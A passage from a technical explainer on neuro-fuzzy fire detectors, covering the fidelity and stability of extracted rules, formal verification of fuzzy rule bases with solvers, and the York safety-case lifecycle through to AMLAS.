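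Improving one of these measures tends to make another worse. Adding a "medium" for both smoke and CO to the fitted rules, again with the network's answers as scores, raises fidelity from 97.6% to 99.1% but increases the number of rules from four to nine. With four sensors, there are 81 rules if each sensor has three words and 625 if each has five. Towell and Shavlik had the same problem on two real tasks from molecular biology. They accepted about 300 rules per network from the search for combinations, but noted that closer agreement would take many more. Fidelity also conflicts with accuracy wherever the network is wrong.

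Stability suffers when the network has a lot of freedom, because many different settings of the weights can fit the same recordings about equally well, and the random starting weights decide which one training finds. In Leandro's tests with data generated from known formulas, Levenberg–Marquardt training recovered one formula exactly in five runs out of ten, and another in only one. On MONK-3, the run that produced the 97.2% formula was one of ten, which had a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 21 points. High stability alone proves little, though, because the collapsed proximal networks were perfectly stable.

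Constraints on the membership functions help keep the rules stable across training runs as well as meaningful, because they limit the solutions training can reach. Even so, an expert's approval applies only to one trained rule base. If the manufacturer retrains the network with an extra month of recordings, the rules may change even if accuracy barely changes, and an expert will have to review them again.

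## What can be proved about a fuzzy rule base

A proof can show that a detector has an exactly stated property for every possible reading, whereas testing covers only the readings tried. Fuzzy rule bases suit proofs well because each one amounts to a formula, often a short one, and a program can check several of its useful properties without any recordings of fires.

### Coverage, consistency and redundancy

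A rule base has coverage if every possible reading activates at least one rule. The example detector has coverage because its four firing strengths always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Coverage can fail when pruning removes a rule. Suppose a program deletes "if smoke is low and CO is high, then 0.6" because the recordings contained few such cases. At 60 ppm of CO with no smoke, no rule fires, and the weighted average becomes 0 divided by 0. In standard computer arithmetic the result is "not a number", and comparing that with 0.5 returns "false", so the detector stays silent. If the smoke reading then rises to 2.04, "smoke is high" becomes true to degree 0.01, only the both-high rule fires, and the output is 1.0.

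To check coverage, a program first confirms that the words for each sensor cover its whole range. This is enough if the rule base has a rule for every combination of words. If some combinations are missing, the program also looks for readings that no rule covers. In a detector like the example, where each word has some readings that no other word covers, every missing combination leaves some readings without a rule.

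A rule base is consistent if no two rules give incompatible outputs for the same reading. Fuzzy rules overlap on purpose, so neighbouring rules always give slightly different scores, which the detector averages. A program therefore checks only for strong conflicts. For every pair of rules, it computes the highest degree to which one reading can satisfy both, and it reports the pair if that degree is high and the scores are far apart. In the example, no reading satisfies two rules to a degree above 0.5. But if training produced two rules with the same antecedent and scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the detector would act on their average of 0.5, which is far from both scores.

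A rule is redundant if deleting it changes no output. This can be checked by deleting each rule in turn and computing the largest change in output. A repeated rule counts twice in a weighted average, so a reviewer can't dismiss it as harmless, as one could in ordinary logic. If "smoke high and CO low, then 0.3" appears twice in the example detector, the CO level that triggers the alarm in thick smoke rises from 31.4 to 37.8 ppm.

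### Output bounds and monotonicity

The score always stays within its output bounds. A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers it averages, so the example's output stays between 0 and 1. This argument holds only when each rule's score is a constant. The ANFIS-style consequent 0.1s + 0.01c + 0.2 reaches 2.2 at a smoke reading of 10 and 100 ppm of CO, so for rules of that kind a program also has to compute each formula's minimum and maximum over the sensors' ranges.

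A detector is monotone if more of a danger sign never lowers its score. In the example, the output is 0.3a + 0.6b + 0.1ab. If a rises by d while b stays the same, the output changes by d(0.3 + 0.1b). If b rises by d while a stays the same, the output changes by d(0.6 + 0.1a). Neither change can be negative. Since a never falls when smoke rises, and b never falls when CO rises, more smoke or more CO can't lower the score.

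A program can do the same for any four scores. When a rises, the output changes at the rate

(score for smoke high, CO low − score for both low) × (1 − b) + (score for both high − score for smoke low, CO high) × b.

This is an average of two differences between neighbouring scores, so it is never negative if both differences are zero or more. The check therefore only requires comparing neighbours in the table of scores. It also works for larger tables, as long as at most two neighbouring words apply to each sensor reading and their degrees add up to 1.

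The comparison can pass even when the detector is badly wrong if the membership functions have other shapes, such as the bell curves popular in neuro-fuzzy networks. Suppose "low CO" is a wide bell centred on 20 ppm with a width (standard deviation) of 30, and "high CO" is a narrow one centred on 60 with a width of 10. Between 50 and 80 ppm, "high" fits better than "low". Above 80 ppm, "low" fits better again, and at 150 ppm nearly all the weight goes to the rules for low CO, even though the rules themselves would look normal.

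### How the number of rules grows

With three words for each sensor, adding a fifth sensor increases the rule base from 81 rules to 3⁵ = 243. Checking monotonicity then takes 810 comparisons between neighbouring rules, and checking consistency takes 29,403 between pairs of rules. A computer can do both in well under a second, but few people would do them without a mistake.

A single table stops being practical soon after that. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 sensor values to estimate how many flights a jet engine has left. With three words per sensor, one table would need 1,594,323 rules. The paper instead uses a tree of small rule bases with 411 rules in total. The tree estimates each component's health from the sensor values, then damage from health, and then remaining life from damage.

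They also built in some properties so that training cannot break them. In the upper levels of the tree, training chooses increments of zero or more, and the scores are running totals of these increments, so they can only rise with damage (or, for remaining life, only fall). In the example detector, the increments would be 0.3 for smoke, 0.6 for CO and an extra 0.1 for both together, which add up to 1.0 for the both-high rule. Training could never push the both-high score below the sum of the other two. This is stricter than monotonicity requires, since a both-high score of 0.8 would also give a monotone detector.

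Henry and colleagues list bounds, monotonicity and coverage as candidates for proof, because they ran no solver. These properties hold under stated conditions, such as degrees that add up to 1. Monotonicity applies only from estimated damage upwards. The lowest rule bases, which turn sensor values into estimates of health, have freely fitted scores, so a worse sensor value is not guaranteed to lead to a worse estimate.

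### What reading the rules one at a time misses

At a smoke reading of 4 and 40 ppm of CO, both signs are "high" to degree 0.5, so all four rules fire with strength 0.25. The output is the plain average of the four scores, 0.475, and the alarm does not sound. Someone who has approved the rule "if smoke is high and CO is high, then 1.0" might well expect an alarm when both signs are moderately high. No single rule contradicts that expectation, because the decision depends on the average of all four scores.

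Even in the thickest smoke, where the output is 0.3 + 0.7b, the alarm does not sound until CO reaches about 31.4 ppm. This is due to the rule "if smoke is high and CO is low, then 0.3", because "CO is low" is still true to degree 0.71 at that concentration. A reviewer could miss this, since the rule looks like a sensible precaution against steam and "low" suggests hardly any CO.

Now suppose a further round of training lowers the score of the both-high rule from 1.0 to 0.55:

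| | CO low | CO high |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke low | 0 | 0.6 |
| Smoke high | 0.3 | 0.55 |

Each rule still looks reasonable by itself, and the both-high rule still gives an alarm. The output is now 0.3a + 0.6b − 0.35ab, and it changes with a at the rate 0.3 − 0.35b. That rate is negative when b is above about 0.86, or 54.3 ppm of CO, so above that level extra smoke lowers the detector's output for fire.

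The reversal happens not to suppress any alarms, because the score in that region never falls below 0.51. The same change does much more harm elsewhere. In thick smoke the detector now needs 52 ppm of CO to sound, instead of 31.4. With no smoke it needs 53.3 ppm, so the smoke reading now makes almost no difference. A monotonicity check would not report this problem itself. If training had stopped at a score of 0.6, the detector would have passed the check but still needed 46.7 ppm of CO to sound in thick smoke.

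A program needs no knowledge of fires to find the reversal, because it only has to check that 0.55 is less than 0.6. It can also compute the limit of 31.4 ppm exactly and prove that the detector is silent below it, but an expert has to judge whether that silence is dangerous. The silence at 4 and 40 ppm violates none of the properties defined so far, so a program will report it only if an expert has written a requirement such as "the alarm sounds whenever both signs are at least half high".

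### Letting a solver look for the counterexample

An automated solver can test a written requirement against the whole rule base. As Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017) explain in *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*, the engineer negates the requirement and uses the solver to search for values that satisfy the negation. Any values it finds are a counterexample, and if it proves that none exist, the original requirement holds for every input.

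For the example detector, the engineer could ask for values of a and b between 0.5 and 1 that make 0.3a + 0.6b + 0.1ab less than 0.5. The solver could return a = b = 0.5, which gives an output of 0.475. If the engineer instead asks for values between 0 and 1 that push the output above 1, the solver reports that none exist, which proves that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs in that range.

In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues applied this method to a fuzzy controller that balances an upright pendulum. Its two inputs are the pendulum's angle error and the rate at which that error changes. Each input has seven words, which gives 49 rules. The controller was tuned using expert knowledge and a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random changes. The method doesn't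 depend on how the controller's numbers were obtained, so it would work equally well after neural-network training.

The membership functions are triangles whose degrees add up to 1, and the rules combine degrees by multiplication, as in the example detector. The controller therefore splits into 36 regions, and in each one the output is a constant plus a multiple of each input and a multiple of their product, like the formula 0.3a + 0.6b + 0.1ab. Arnett and colleagues gave the 36 formulas to Z3, a solver from Microsoft, which proved that all of them meet the requirement that the controller push back whenever the pendulum is off balance and moving further away. They then planted a bad rule that pushed the wrong way, and Z3 located the region where it broke the requirement. This showed that they had stated the requirement correctly, although an attentive reader could have spotted the bad rule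 in the table.

Their second requirement, that a chosen energy-like quantity never increases, was harder. Showing this is a standard way to prove that a system settles down. Simulations on a grid of inputs showed no increase, but Z3 found increases in eight of the 36 regions, at values between the grid points. This is the best evidence in the paper for using a solver, though it didn't mean that the pendulum would fall over. In 5,000 further simulations that started in those eight regions, the controller appeared stable, so the chosen quantity may have been wrong for the proof. A proof can fail because the system is faulty or because the requirement was badly chosen, and somebody has to work out which.

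Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023), in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, studied a larger system that had learned by itself. It controls a small force of soldiers, a medical aircraft and a tank in the video game StarCraft 2. It has 150 rules in a tree of small rule bases. A single rule base would have needed over 39 million, too many for the 32 GB of memory in their computer. After a genetic algorithm had trained the system on 9,000 simulated battles, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips checked it against four requirements from people who knew the game. It met one and failed three.

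One requirement was that a soldier in very good health who is not under attack should get a healing priority below 0.25. It failed for a soldier in perfect health, who got a priority of 0.3 because one rule gave "low" where it should have given "very low". An expert reading the rules could have caught this mistake.

Another failure was more like the example detector's silence at 4 and 40 ppm. The tank should not fire if the blast would hit a weakened friendly soldier, unless the shot would do very high damage to the enemy. The solver found a case in which the tank's firing priority was 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. Three rule bases together produced that number, and no single rule was clearly at fault. Ernest and colleagues lowered the scores in the rule base that judges whether a shot is safe until the proof succeeded, and noted that changing either of the others would probably have worked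 too. After the repairs, they proved all the requirements. Ernest and both colleagues work for Thales, which sells the software they used. Outsiders cannot repeat the proofs because the trained system is not public.

Work on drones has had mixed results. Cook and colleagues report a proof that their fuzzy controllers always turn a drone in the correct direction to avoid another aircraft. A later paper, *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation* (Arnett, Ernest and colleagues, 2020), covers a drone that must stay inside a corridor. According to Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), which the research team approved, one of the system's four requirements was that the drone must turn away from any side wall less than 50 metres away. The trained system still violated several requirements. Henry and colleagues cite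 the same paper as having "verified" the drone's fuzzy system, so it is worth asking whether "verified" in a detector's documentation means that the detector passed the check or only that somebody ran it.

### Proving a rule against a network

The solvers above worked on the rules themselves. If the developer installs a neural network and uses the rules only to describe it, each rule must be proved true of the network. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presented an early method, validity interval analysis. It gives every unit an interval that its output must lie within. To prove "if the readings are in this range, then there is a fire", the method assumes that the readings are in the range but the network outputs "no fire". It then shrinks the intervals step by step, forwards and backwards through the layers, removing values that conflict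 with the other intervals. If an interval becomes empty, the assumption was impossible and the rule is true of the network.

The unit from the previous section, sigmoid(s + 0.1c − 7), shows both possible outcomes. It signals a fire when its output is at least 0.5, which happens when s + 0.1c is at least 7.

- For the rule "if smoke is at least 4 and CO is at least 40 ppm, then there is a fire", the sum is at least 4 + 4 − 7 = 1. "No fire" needs a sum below 0. No value is both, so the rule is proved.
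- For the rule "if smoke is at least 4 and CO is at least 25 ppm, then there is a fire", the sum can be as low as −0.5, so there is no contradiction. Going backwards, the method shrinks the intervals to smoke between 4 and 4.5 and CO between 25 and 30 ppm. Any reading that breaks the rule must lie there, and the reading of 4 and 25 ppm does break it.

In a network with several layers, the method can also fail to prove a true rule, because it treats each layer separately and this makes the intervals wider than necessary. It never proves a false rule, which would be the worse error in a safety check.

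Thrun tested the method on a network that had learned, from 8,192 examples, where the tip of a robot arm ends up for given joint angles. The rules had to separate safe angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. The program started from a single random position, proved the rule for that point, and widened the range as long as the proof held. One rule had only two conditions, a second joint angle of at most 90.5° and a third of at most 27.3°, and covered 17.1% of all positions. But the first ten rules together covered only 30.2%, the first thousand 61.6%, and the first ten thousand 84.4%. The remaining positions were mainly those with the tip close to the table, where a mistake matters most. For a fire detector, the equivalent would be weak and early fires near the alarm threshold. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

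### Three questions about extracted rules

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, asked how hard such proofs are in general. (He believed that nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, but Thrun's method does just that.) He posed three questions: whether a given set of rules is true of a given network, whether the rules are consistent, and whether they are exhaustive. He considered four types of rule:

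- Propositional rules use ranges, as in "if CO is above 50 ppm and smoke is between 3 and 5, then the output is above 0.5".
- Oblique rules can also use weighted sums, as in "if smoke plus a tenth of CO exceeds 7".
- M-of-N rules count conditions, as in "if at least two of these three hold".
- Monotonicity rules relate two readings, as in "more smoke and more CO never lower the output".

Wurm proved that checking any of the four types is co-NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative sum and leave a positive one unchanged. He proved a similar result for networks whose signals are all on or off and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1.

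"Co-NP" means that if a rule is false, there is short evidence against it, such as a reading that breaks the rule, and a computer can check that evidence quickly. A true rule may have no evidence that is equally quick to check. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other of this kind, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve many other problems quickly. People have looked for such a method for decades without finding one. The known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

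This result is about the worst case. To prove it, Wurm built networks that encode difficult logic puzzles. In one of the proofs for on-off networks, all the difficulty comes from the rule's "if" part, which can be a logical formula of any complexity. No expert would review a rule like that. His argument also suggests a way to check small networks. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear, and finding a reading that breaks the rule means solving a set of linear inequalities, which is fast. There are at most 1,024 patterns for ten hidden units and about a million for 20, so a computer can try them all. Trying every pattern is infeasible for a network with thousands of units, although a solver may still succeed by ruling out many at once.

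Wurm calls a set of rules "consistent" if some network could obey all of them together, and "exhaustive" if they leave at most one possible output for every reading, which is a much stronger condition than coverage. The rule "if CO is above 60 ppm, then the output is 1" is consistent but not exhaustive, because it doesn't restrict the output for any other reading. For the first three types of rule, checking either property is at least as hard as any problem in co-NP.

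Any constant output satisfies every monotonicity rule, even the output of a fire detector that never sounds. Monotonicity rules are therefore always consistent and never exhaustive.

Wurm also proved that a finite set of rules of the first three types can fully determine a network's output only if that output is constant. Wherever the output varies, there is a small region in which every rule applies either throughout or not at all, and one can shift the output slightly there without breaking any rule. The theorem concerns the exact score, so rules can still describe exactly which inputs set off a network's yes-or-no alarm, though the list may be very long.

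His results do not apply directly to rule bases like the one in the example. He interprets a fuzzy rule such as "if smoke is high and CO is high, then the fire score is high" as a monotonicity rule, which drops the membership functions and the scores. His networks also do not use the S-shaped sigmoid.

### From the rules to the device

A proof about rules applies to a network only if the two are equivalent. The rules fitted to the network sigmoid(s + 0.1c − 7) in the previous section sound the alarm at a smoke reading of 4.8 and 20 ppm of CO, but the network does not. It is easy to prove that the rules sound the alarm at every smoke reading of 4.8 or more, because they are monotone and their score doesn't change when CO falls below 20 ppm, but the same statement is false for the network.

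If exact equivalence cannot be proved, a proven limit on the difference can be used instead. For smoke between 2 and 6 and CO between 20 and 60 ppm, the score from those fitted rules is never more than 0.13 above the network's. Any reading in that range for which the rules give at least 0.63 will therefore also set off the network's alarm, a guarantee that fidelity does not provide.

Proofs like Wurm's assume exact arithmetic. Even when the device runs the rules themselves, a cheap chip rounds, so an output that should be exactly 0.5 can come out as 0.499. Developers can allow for this by proving that each requirement holds with a small margin.

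Missing requirements are a bigger problem because the solver cannot detect them. The tank requirement in the StarCraft study protected friendly soldiers whose health was between 0.15 and 0.40. In one simulated battle, the tank fired on a group of enemies and killed a friendly soldier whose health was below 0.15, which did not violate the requirement. Ernest and colleagues also proved a stricter version, under which the tank never harms a friendly soldier. In their demonstration, the tank held its fire while the enemy killed every friendly soldier, and the mission failed.

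The drones of Cook and colleagues always turned the correct way, but some still collided in simulations of busy airspace. The avoidance system prevented 99.98% of mid-air collisions when it worked without the separate system that keeps drones well apart. The engine model of Henry and colleagues is guaranteed by design to estimate zero remaining life once any component's estimated damage is complete. When only the fan wears out, however, the sensors barely show it, so the estimated damage rises only part of the way and the model predicts too much remaining life. The guarantee still holds because it covers only estimated damage, not actual damage.

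The example detector has a gap of this kind too. If its CO sensor dies and reports 0 ppm, b is 0 and the score can never exceed 0.3, so the detector will miss every fire. It still has coverage and consistency, its output stays between 0 and 1, and it is monotone. To catch the fault, someone has to think of a dead sensor, usually during a hazard analysis, and write a requirement that the detector report it.

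## How expert review enters a safety argument

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for dangers such as a dead CO sensor. Its results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Between 2003 and 2007, Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and Jim Austin at the University of York published the most fully developed scheme for bringing learned fuzzy rules into a safety case. They later used it for jet engine control, and not all of it applies to alarms.

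### Looking for hazards rule by rule

*Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) describes two established methods of hazard analysis. In function failure analysis, analysts consider what happens if each function of a system is missing or wrong, and look for a design change that would help. In a software hazard and operability study, a team considers what guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" would mean at every point in the system. For each hazard, the team notes causes, consequences and recommendations.

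Fuzzy rules suit both methods because each rule is a small function with a meaning. In the example detector, one rule is "if smoke is high and CO is low, then 0.3". The guide word "less" prompts reviewers to ask what happens if the score of 0.3 is too low. One possible failure is that the alarm stays silent during the armchair fire, which produces thick smoke and 25 ppm of CO. Raising the score to 0.43 would increase the output there from 0.3875 to 0.43 × 0.875 + 1.0 × 0.125 = 0.501, enough to sound the alarm. The guide word "more" prompts reviewers to consider a score that is too high. In the steamy bathroom, the output equals this rule's score, so a score of 0.5 or above would set off the alarm at every shower.

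The experts can now write down that the score must lie between 0.43 and just under 0.5, giving the armchair as the reason for one limit and steam for the other. This is much more useful than a signature next to the rule, because an engineer can check the limits and a fire laboratory can check the reasons for them.

### Why good test results were not enough

When Kurd and Kelly began their work, neural networks in safety-related systems were mostly used to advise people, who made the final decisions. Researchers had tried to move networks beyond this advisory role by improving their performance, for example by training several different networks and combining their answers. These combinations made few errors on test data, but engineers could still examine each network only through its inputs and outputs.

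A low error rate on a test set does not identify the hazards that remain, and it can make a detector look more reliable than it is. For example, a detector that misses one fire in ten still has a 6% chance of catching all 27 fires in a test as large as the US Navy's. Kurd and Kelly judged that studying outputs alone could not support the claim that a network computes the right function, so they wanted analysis of the network's inner structure, with a meaningful description for each parameter.

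Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, distinguish process-based arguments, which rest on how people built a system, from product-based arguments, which rest on how the system behaves. An earlier proposal for certifying neural networks had devoted many of its requirements to matters like team management and coding, but a well-managed team can still train a network that misses smouldering fires. They accept evidence about process only where it shows how the process dealt with a specific hazard.

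The 2003 paper was right about process. It criticizes testing but concludes that a safety case for a critical application needs arguments from both analysis and tests.

### Four criteria for a network's behaviour

The York group drew their safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses boxes for claims and links each claim to the claims or evidence below it. The top claim is that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function. Four criteria support it:

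- The network's mapping from inputs to outputs is safe. For the fire detector, this covers the decision at every combination of smoke and CO.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so later learning must not spoil an answer that was right before. A detector that learns to ignore shower steam must still respond to the armchair.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs, such as a CO reading stuck at 0 ppm, by rejecting them or by giving a safe output anyway. The 2003 paper makes this criterion optional, depending on the application.
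- It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input. The suggested safeguards include bounds on the output and a separate monitor.

In 2003 the first criterion required the function to be mapped "correctly", meaning that it matched the intended function. By 2007 "safely" had replaced "correctly". This is an improvement, since developers often train a network because nobody can write down the intended function, but they can list hazards and check for each one.

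The fourth criterion suits a controller better than an alarm. Some fuel settings are always dangerous for an engine, so a limiter can block them. An alarm has only two outputs, and each is right in some situations and hazardous in others. Keeping the score between 0 and 1 prevents neither missed detections nor false alarms. A detector's safety argument therefore depends mostly on the first criterion, where reading the rules also helps most.

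Kurd, Kelly and Austin list the faults that could violate each criterion. Some of these faults would not appear in the rules, such as the network growing too large for its memory while learning or taking too long to produce an output.

### The W-shaped lifecycle

The York lifecycle is shaped like a W, with human-readable rules at the top and network training at the bottom. It starts with rules, goes down to training, returns to rules, goes down again for a more restricted kind of training, and ends with rules. Each descent requires an algorithm that inserts rules into a network, and each ascent requires rule extraction.

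Kurd, Kelly and Austin outline the experts' tasks but do not prescribe forms, so the last column of this table lists what each task produces.

| Step | What the experts receive | What they decide | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing initial rules | Informal requirements and existing knowledge of the problem | Which rules to start with, and what could go wrong in the real world | A first rule base and a list of hazards |
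| First hazard analysis | The initial rules | How each rule could lead to a hazard, and which rules are critical | Extra rules against particular hazards, and training data aimed at critical rules |
| Review during the first training | Rules extracted from the partly trained network | Whether training has introduced a hazard | Corrected rules, or new training data |
| Second hazard analysis | The refined rules | How far later learning may change each rule | Limits on later learning |
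| Review during later learning | The adapted rules, whenever someone extracts them | Whether the changes reflect a change in the environment | An updated rule base for maintenance |

For the fire detector, the experts would start with the four familiar rules, which an engineer would enter as the network's starting values. The first training, which the York group call dynamic learning, can adjust these rules and add new ones. Suppose it lowers the score for "smoke high and CO high" from 1.0 to 0.55, so that extra smoke can lower the output, as in the earlier example. At the next review, the experts could restore the score by hand, and could also ask for more recordings in which both signs are high, in case the training data had too few.

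The lifecycle places this review between epochs, which are complete passes through the training data. Training often takes hundreds of epochs, too many for experts to read the rules after each one, so a team would have to pick a few points at which to pause training for review.

The experts' corrections then go back into the network for what the York group call static learning, which may adjust existing rules within limits but may not add any. It can continue after the device goes into use. The limits are important because if the recordings pulled a score down to 0.3 and the experts raise it to 0.43, more training on similar recordings will tend to pull it down again.

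### "Partial but safe"

The initial rules will usually be incomplete, and the final ones may be too. The York group accepts this in its "partial-but-safe" approach, which allows a network to cover only part of the intended function, provided that experts have found and dealt with all the hazards in that part. Certification can then apply to the partial function. Requiring completeness would defeat the purpose of using a network, and often nobody could establish it anyway.

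A partial fire detector, whose rules cover only some readings, can miss a fire if it does nothing when a reading falls outside them, as when pruning left the example detector silent at 60 ppm of CO. It is safe only if it recognises such readings and responds sensibly, for example by signalling a fault or falling back on a plain threshold. This fallback then needs its own hazard analysis.

### Limits on what the network may learn

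The lifecycle did not specify a particular network. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) bases its network on an existing neuro-fuzzy design, the fuzzy self-organising map. An ordinary self-organising map spreads its units over the space of possible readings, and each unit stands for the readings near it. In the fuzzy version, each unit is a fuzzy rule like those in the example detector. Kurd and Kelly added constraints derived from hazard analysis and called the result a safety critical artificial neural network, or SCANN.

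Since each parameter belongs to a readable rule, experts can turn a hazard into a permitted range for that parameter. In the fire detector, they might freeze the membership functions and two of the scores, and let training adjust the other two:

- "Smoke high and CO low" may score between 0.45 and 0.49.
- "Smoke high and CO high" may score between 0.9 and 1.0.

The output for the armchair is lowest when both scores are at their minimum. It is then 0.45 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.506, so the alarm still sounds. For shower steam with CO at or below 20 ppm, the output is highest when the first score is at its maximum. It is then at most 0.49, so the detector stays silent. Both requirements therefore hold for every version of the detector that later learning can produce. Testing the current detector or having an expert approve its current scores can't establish this.

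The ranges must be compatible with each other, however. A score of 0.43 was enough for the armchair when the both-high score was 1.0, but if the both-high score falls to 0.9, the output drops to 0.489 and the alarm does not sound. Changing the membership functions can cause a worse problem. If training could move the start of "high CO" from 20 to 25 ppm, the rules would produce the same output for the armchair and the steamy bathroom whatever the scores, so no scores would satisfy both requirements.

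Every adjustable parameter needs a lower and an upper limit, so the example detector would need up to 16 limits. With four sensors and three words for each, the scores alone would need 162 limits. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues (2009), in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, admit that such limits are "impractical for safety engineers to determine" when a controller has multiple inputs. This is a serious problem for a method that relies on manual hazard analysis to set limits, because most detectors that need machine learning have several sensors.

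The York group also wanted constraints to rule out sudden jumps in the output and gaps in coverage. Each guarantee applies only to failures that the hazard analysis has identified.

### The gas-turbine study

Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, took a SCANN for a jet engine through the whole lifecycle. Controllers in such an engine set the fuel flow, the exhaust nozzle area and the angle of the vanes that guide air into the compressor. One hazard is surge, in which violent pulsations of air run through the engine and can reduce its thrust or destroy it.

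They used their own simulation tool to connect the SCANN to a computer model of a gas-turbine engine. According to the paper's abstract, the solution could adapt to changes such as engine wear and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches, and the simulation results illustrated its benefits and safety.

The study shows that the lifecycle can be applied to a demanding control problem, but it is much weaker as evidence of safety. The SCANN's designers ran the study themselves, and they used a simulated engine, which can fail only in ways that somebody has programmed into it. The task also did not involve detection, so the study provides little evidence about missed hazards or false alarms.

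In 2009 Kurd, Kelly and colleagues acknowledged another weakness. The SCANN's limits stay fixed while it learns, and in unexpected conditions they "may instantly become invalid". Their example is the surge margin, which measures how far an engine is from surge. In normal operation the controller aims for a margin of 6.6%. If the aircraft has to avoid a collision, the pilot needs all the thrust the engine can give, and a margin of 1% becomes acceptable. A controller that kept to the normal limit would protect the engine but might cause the loss of the aircraft by restricting thrust.

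Fire detectors have a less obvious version of this problem. The steam limit of 0.49 makes sense on a landing next to a bathroom. But if the owner moves the detector to a dry storeroom, steam is no longer a likely explanation for what looks like thick smoke, and the limit only delays the alarm.

Kurd and colleagues proposed that the control system work out new limits while the engine is running. It would rank the current risks, search for new fuzzy rules, and test the candidates on an accurate model of the engine before using one. Experts would prepare goals, engine models and a stock of solutions for foreseeable emergencies beforehand. Nobody would read a new rule base before it took effect, so the safety argument would depend heavily on the engine model. Kurd and colleagues wrote that much work remained.

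### What the argument assumes

The York argument can work only if the hazard list is complete, the limits are right, the rules describe the network, and the reviewers are competent. The evidence for these conditions is very uneven.

The claim that the rules are faithful to the network has the best support, because the units of a fuzzy self-organising map are the rules themselves. This does not hold for the whole lifecycle, since Kurd, Kelly and Austin also allow a model based on Towell and Shavlik's knowledge-based networks, whose extracted rules only approximate the network. With that model, developers would have to check each time that the rules are faithful.

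The completeness of the hazard list is an assumption throughout. The 2009 argument requires a known and "intentionally complete" list and relies on conventional safety processes to produce it. Readable rules help experts find hazards, as the armchair example showed, but they direct attention to the hazards they already mention. Burning alcohol gives off very little smoke or CO, so an expert reviewing four rules about smoke and CO may never think of it. The third criterion, on faulty inputs, helps here by prompting someone to ask about the dead sensor.

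A calculation can show that limits enforce a requirement, as the two-line calculation did for the two scores above. But whether the requirement is right depends on facts about armchairs, steam and the place where the detector is installed. On that second question, the York group's later work is evidence against the assumption, at least for controllers with many inputs or changing conditions.

The lifecycle also relies on the assumption that experts will notice a dangerous rule when they see one. They have five opportunities to do so, but these are not independent checks because the same people do every reading. The lifecycle includes no way to measure how often reviewers miss something, which would require experiments on reviewers.

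In the 2007 article on the SCANN, Kurd and Kelly write that it "allows certified learning and generalisation for high criticality roles". This claim is far too strong, because they had only a way to build a certification argument and a study in simulation. Certification is a decision about a particular device in a particular use, and it would need evidence for all four assumptions. The companion article on the lifecycle uses the more careful phrase "potential safety arguments".

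### From the York lifecycle to AMLAS

Some later work also linked fuzzy rules to safety cases, but without a neural network. Timperley (2015), in *The Integration of Explanation-Based Learning and Fuzzy Control*, derived fuzzy rules for aircraft power management from general control strategies written by people. Each derivation is a chain of reasons leading to the rule. Timperley added safety knowledge to these chains and used them to generate skeletal safety cases. In simulated flights, rules derived this way improved energy consumption.

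Deriving a rule from strategies shows a reviewer why the rule exists, which neural training does not. When training lowers a score from 1.0 to 0.55, the only justification is that the new score reduced the error on the recordings. However, a derived rule is only as sound as the strategies behind it, and a skeletal safety case still needs evidence.

Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, reported that proving such systems acceptably safe was still "considered impossible in the current state of the art". One of the main obstacles they named was showing how a network reaches its conclusions, much as Kurd and Kelly had said 16 years earlier.

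York's later answer is broader than the SCANN. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. AMLAS combines a process with safety case patterns, which are reusable arguments that developers complete for their own system. It has six stages:

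1. Define the scope of the safety argument for the component.
2. Derive safety requirements for it from the hazards of the whole system.
3. Manage the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model.
6. Deploy it in the system.

The University of York offers the guidance for download on its *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page, and *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) gives a more recent account. Its worked example is an object detector for a self-driving car. Such detectors typically have millions of weights and no rule base, so AMLAS cannot depend on experts reading rules, and none of its six stages is set aside for that.

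This is a change from the York work of 2003 to 2007, in which the whole lifecycle depended on readable rules. Hazard analysis remains, but it now produces requirements for the component regardless of how the component works internally. Data also have their own stage, whereas the W-shaped lifecycle treats them mainly as something the experts can request more of.

In a survey of AI in safety-critical systems, Perez Cerrolaza (2023) found that, despite AMLAS, there was still no generally accepted approach to developing them.

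A developer of a neuro-fuzzy detector could still use expert review within AMLAS, mainly in two of its stages. When requirements are being derived, experts can go through draft rules with guide words and propose requirements such as "the alarm must sound in thick smoke with 25 ppm of CO". During verification, their reading of the trained rules can count as evidence alongside calculations like the one that gave 0.506 and tests on recordings kept out of training. The developer would then have to state in the safety case which requirement each piece of evidence supports, not just that the experts approved the rules.

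## Case reports of detectors and related systems whose learned rules were examined

The York scheme had no way to measure how often reviewers miss a dangerous rule. Reports on real systems whose rules someone has examined might show how often this happens, but most describe the network in detail and devote at most one sentence to the examination.

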